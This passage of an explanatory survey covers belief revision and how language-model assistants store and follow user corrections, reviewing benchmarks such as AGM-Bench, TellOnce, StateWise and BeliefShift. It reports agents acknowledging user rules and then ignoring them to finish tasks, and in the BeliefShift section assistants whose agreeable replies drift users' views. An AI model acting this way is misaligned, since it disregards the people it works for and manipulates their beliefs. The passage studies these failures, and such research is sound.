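If the old and new sets have worlds in common, φ₁ is true in exactly those worlds, so revising by φ₁ removes the worlds the network has dropped. φ₂ is false in exactly the worlds the network has added, so contracting by φ₂ adds them. If the two sets have no world in common, φ₁ is true in exactly the worlds of the new set, and the contraction changes nothing. Aravanis uses moderate contraction, which ranks the worlds where φ₂ is false above all others except those the agent still considers possible. The revision satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, and the contraction satisfies their counterparts for contraction.

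The theorem in effect requires that the network's answer to any given input change at most once during training. Aravanis notes that training doesn't guarantee this, and illustrates it with the three-input network and another small network that learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 30 images. Each image has 100 black-or-white pixels, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to check. This requirement also excludes some ordinary users. If someone asks for tables, then for none, then for tables again, a network that follows these requests has to change its answer twice.

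Even when the condition holds, the theorem doesn't predict the next training step, because φ₁ and φ₂ both depend on Kᵢ₊₁ and nobody can write them down until the step is over. Neither sentence is the user's correction. If a correction had no effect on the network, φ₁ would restate the network's existing beliefs, and the description would still fit.

The problem is clearer in an earlier theorem by Aravanis, which describes each step by full meet revision and full meet contraction and requires no conditions. The same construction works for any change from one consistent belief set to another, including a change that erases every correction the user has made. To prove Success for a network, one would have to derive φ₁ from the user's correction before training began, and then show that training makes the network accept φ₁.

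## Do language models act on a revised set of corrections?

However an assistant revises its written corrections, a language model still has to work out what the revised list implies for the task and then act on it, and language models make mistakes at both steps. The formal theories assume that an agent that accepts a sentence also accepts its consequences, and they don't cover what the agent does next.

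### Reasoning from changed information

*AGM-Bench* (2026) directly tests whether language models revise beliefs as the theory requires. It covers Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality, Preservation, and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision. Across 2,400 artificial scenarios, all seven models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves. But they systematically violated Inclusion, which the benchmark treats as minimal change, and Preservation, which requires a model to keep unrelated beliefs unchanged.

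Preservation is closer to Parikh's principle of relevance than to the AGM postulates, so a model can fail this part of the test without violating those postulates. Users would still have reason to complain if their spelling rule disappeared.

Under repeated revision, the models kept using information the scenario had withdrawn and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Telling a model to change its beliefs more readily might fix the first problem, but it would probably make the second worse. Two reasoning models from January 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, improved on single revisions but deteriorated faster than ordinary chat models over a series.

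Newer models have trouble with revision too. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of candidate rules and a series of number triples, each labelled "yes" or "no" by a hidden rule. After each triple, the model had to name every candidate that still fitted. For example, the candidates might be "the numbers ascend", "they add up to more than 10" and "they span at most 5". If the answer for 3, 8, 1 is no, the sum rule is eliminated, because the numbers add up to 12. If a correction then changes the answer to yes, the sum rule is restored and the other two are eliminated. An agent with a belief base gets this right by replacing one entry and recomputing the consequences.

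In a pilot study of 135 examples that also contained irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20.0 and 46.7 per cent. Xu and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, in more detail, and counted a case as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. The model failed 60.0 per cent of the cases with a correction and 47.0 per cent of those in which new triples changed nothing. Detailed instructions for keeping track of the evidence raised these rates to 69.0 and 49.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded naming the right candidates cut them to 8.0 and 6.0 per cent. It also cut failures after a correction from 62.7 to 21.4 per cent on a task about circuit faults that the model had not trained on.

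Xu and colleagues marked the answers with a program that works out the right list exactly. An assistant could use such a program to revise its corrections instead of leaving this reasoning to the model, provided it can translate the user's words into logic. The model would then only have to follow the revised list.

### Having a correction and following it

To measure obedience, Zhou and colleagues, who built TellOnce, took 19 tasks from one person's work with coding agents. They wrote 29 checks for these tasks, such as whether the agent had removed its debug files. They left the relevant preferences out of the task descriptions and supplied them in several other ways. The results are averages over six models:

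| What the agent received | Checks passed (%) |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6 |
| Up to five past corrections, retrieved by a memory system called Mem0 | 42.5 |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0 |
| All 29 rules | 55.0 |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1 |

Written rules prevented only about a third of the violations that occurred without them. Agents did no better with the relevant rules alone than with the full list, so clutter doesn't seem to be the reason. Typically, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan but then didn't follow it, or it put finishing the task first. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap. The best condition combined explanations of when each rule applied with checks on the agent's work, so the comparison can't show how much each measure contributed. The percentages also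 reflect one user's preferences and could differ for someone else.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, measured separately whether agents chose the right behaviour and whether they carried it out. The agents had to select a setting, such as "terse", before replying to a simulated user. When told which setting the user wanted, four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, selected it 96 to 100 per cent of the time. After a correct choice, replies matched the setting 95 per cent of the time for 25 of the settings, but only 60 per cent of the time for the five hardest.

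Three of those five settings were to be terse, to hide the reasoning, and to offer few options. The other two were thorough ways of asking for missing information. One agent selected the setting to hide its reasoning but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. The models failed where a setting went against their default behavior, which is what users most need to correct.

### How TellOnce learns and enforces a rule

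When a message seems to contain a lasting correction, TellOnce uses a language model to work out what the user rejects, what is still acceptable and where the request applies. The model must support its interpretation with exact quotations. For example, "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires with the task, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a project rule.

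TellOnce then compares the correction with its existing rules. It can keep, revise, replace or split a rule, or add a new one. An exception stays attached to the rule it qualifies, so "except for the board" would become part of the page limit. TellOnce removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. This guards against the needless losses found in *AGM-Bench*, but an outdated rule stays in place if the user never mentions it. For example, the new chief executive never said that she had stopped enjoying Socratic discussion, so TellOnce would keep that preference.

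A current instruction overrides a stored rule for the task at hand, but it changes the rule only if the user means the instruction to last. If the library contains the rule "be concise" and the user says "be detailed this time", the agent writes a long answer and keeps the rule. If the user says "from now on, be more detailed", the agent changes the rule.

A language model decides what kind of change a correction requires and which existing rule it affects, with no formal test of consistency. On 16 real corrections, it chose the right kind of change 15 times, and in 13 of those cases it also identified the right rule. Most errors occurred in libraries with several similar rules. The sample is small, and Zhou and colleagues did not test long interactions in which users repeatedly change their minds.

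TellOnce also prepares a check for each rule that it can verify reliably. It can apply the check before an action, after the agent produces a file, or before the agent delivers its answer. A failed check can block the action or send the work back for revision, up to three times per request in the main tests.

In those tests, three simulated users corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze each memory and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. ClawArena has tasks in a workspace whose files change, and MemoryArena has group travel plans. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference that applied:

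| Test and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem, a graph-based memory | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

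The agents completed the tasks themselves about as well with TellOnce as with the other memories.

Both the stored rules and the checks contribute to the improvement. When GPT-5.6 Luna received TellOnce's relevant rules as plain text, it broke a preference on 49.8 per cent of ClawArena questions, compared with 73.6 per cent with PGMem. Adding checks and repairs lowered this to 34.7 per cent. On MemoryArena, providing the rules as text reduced violations to 14.3 per cent, and adding the checks made almost no difference. Better stored rules can therefore be enough for some tasks, while others also need supervision.

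As the library grows, the agent may not receive the right rule. TellOnce's selection step found 93.3 per cent of the applicable rules in a library of 47, but only 80.0 per cent in a library of 497. A rule that the selection step misses has no effect, however carefully the assistant revised it.

### Withdrawn rules that the model still follows

An assistant also has to stop following a rule when the user withdraws it. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, tested this with 300 scripted conversations in which users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Programs checked every answer. Because the conversations were scripted, Varshney and Yadav could also give the model the exact list of rules in force, which is what a perfect revision method would supply. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

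| What the model received | Current rules followed (%) | Withdrawn rules still followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 79.9 | 13.0 |
| An exact list of current rules | 87.7 | 14.8 |
| The same list, plus withdrawn rules marked "do not follow" | 87.1 | 38.0 |

The exact list helped the model follow current rules but did not help it abandon old ones. The share of conversations without a mistake rose only from 29 to 39 per cent. Listing the withdrawn rules nearly tripled how often the model followed them, apparently because even a prohibition reminds it of the rule.

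Teaching the model to write the list itself didn't help either. On familiar kinds of rules, the trained model gave the exact list, withdrawals included, on 92 per cent of turns, but it still followed 25.8 per cent of the withdrawn rules, up from 11.0 per cent before training. Varshney and Yadav then trained it on pairs of its own answers, mostly to prefer one that respected a withdrawal over one that didn't. This cut the rate to 4.2 per cent, though the final model scored 6.5 points lower than the original on a general instruction-following test.

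Larger models may not have this problem. In *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026), users asked for extra functions in a program and then withdrew one of the requests. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function 1.1 per cent of the time when users had made two requests, and 40.3 per cent when they had made eight. Two stronger models never included it in about 600 answers each.

Zhu also tried replacing the whole conversation with a new list of the current requirements, and none of the 2,968 answers then contained the withdrawn function. The list may have worked better here than in the formatting test because the model could no longer see the old request. The drawback was that between 6.7 and 10.6 per cent of the answers were in a form the checking program could not read. An assistant that keeps withdrawn corrections for its records should probably leave them out of the model's input.

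### Tracking a change of mind or drifting towards agreement

An assistant may also record a change in the user's view that the assistant itself caused. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, in which a user changes their view because of new evidence, from drift, in which the model's influence shifts the view. A user who reads a study and becomes more favourable to a medical treatment has revised their view, and the assistant should update its record. If the user has learned nothing new and the assistant's agreeable replies are making their view more extreme, the change is drift.

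The test contains 2,400 histories of 10 to 50 conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. After each conversation, a model estimates the user's position on several questions. Among seven models from 2024 with access to earlier conversations, GPT-4o was best at following changes based on evidence, scoring 0.83 out of 1 against 0.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was best at resisting drift, scoring 0.81 against GPT-4o's 0.61. Access to earlier conversations raised scores for following changes by 0.09 on average but hardly affected scores for resisting drift.

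Myakala and colleagues conclude that models trade one ability against the other, but this is doubtful because their formula for drift may penalise good tracking. Drift is 1 minus the average cosine between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's actual view. If the user's view stays the same, the model gets full marks however far its estimate has moved. If the view shifts without new evidence, a model that tracks the shift perfectly gets the lowest mark.

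Another measure is easier to interpret. It is how often a model's estimate moves with new evidence minus how often it moves without any. All seven models scored above zero, with Claude at 0.63 and GPT-4o at 0.42, so they did respond more to evidence than to conversation alone.

Users can revise a correction about an assistant's behaviour with a plain statement, whereas revising an opinion about medicine takes evidence. But the assistant may mistake its own influence on the user for such a statement. For example, a user who has given up asking for longer answers can look just like one who prefers short ones.

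### How much a better revision method could help

Suppose the assistant's revised list is right with probability a. The agent does what the user wants with probability e if the list is right and c if it is wrong. Overall, it does what the user wants with probability

ae + (1 − a)c,

so perfect revision would add (1 − a)(e − c).

The results for TellOnce give a rough estimate of these gains, although they come from separate tests. Its revision step was fully right in 13 of 16 cases, so a is about 0.81. Agents passed 55.0 per cent of the checks with all the rules in view and 31.6 per cent with none, which can stand in for e and c. Perfect revision would then add about 4 percentage points. Raising e to 70.1 per cent, with scoped rules and checks, would add about 12 points without any change to revision.

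This assumes that a wrong list is no worse than no list. In a real conflict it may be much worse, because an obedient agent will follow the wrong instruction. But even if c were zero, perfect revision would add only about 10 points.

The gain could be larger with a poor memory. In the test by Li and colleagues, models using the best memory system chose the right setting both before and after a change for only 25.4 per cent of the preferences that changed, compared with 98.3 per cent when they were told the setting. But much of the loss happens before revision could help. In a sample of 334 cases, the three retrieval-based memories gave the model an applicable preference only seven times.

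Revision will also matter more as agents follow rules more reliably. If e rose to 95 per cent and c stayed at 31.6, perfect revision would add about 12 points instead of 4. Revision is still needed when answers are checked, because no board report can pass both a check that it fits on one page and a check that it includes all the figures. TellOnce shows its checker the other applicable rules so that the checker won't fail an answer for including something another rule requires. This may let a long board report pass, but it doesn't settle whether the user wanted one.
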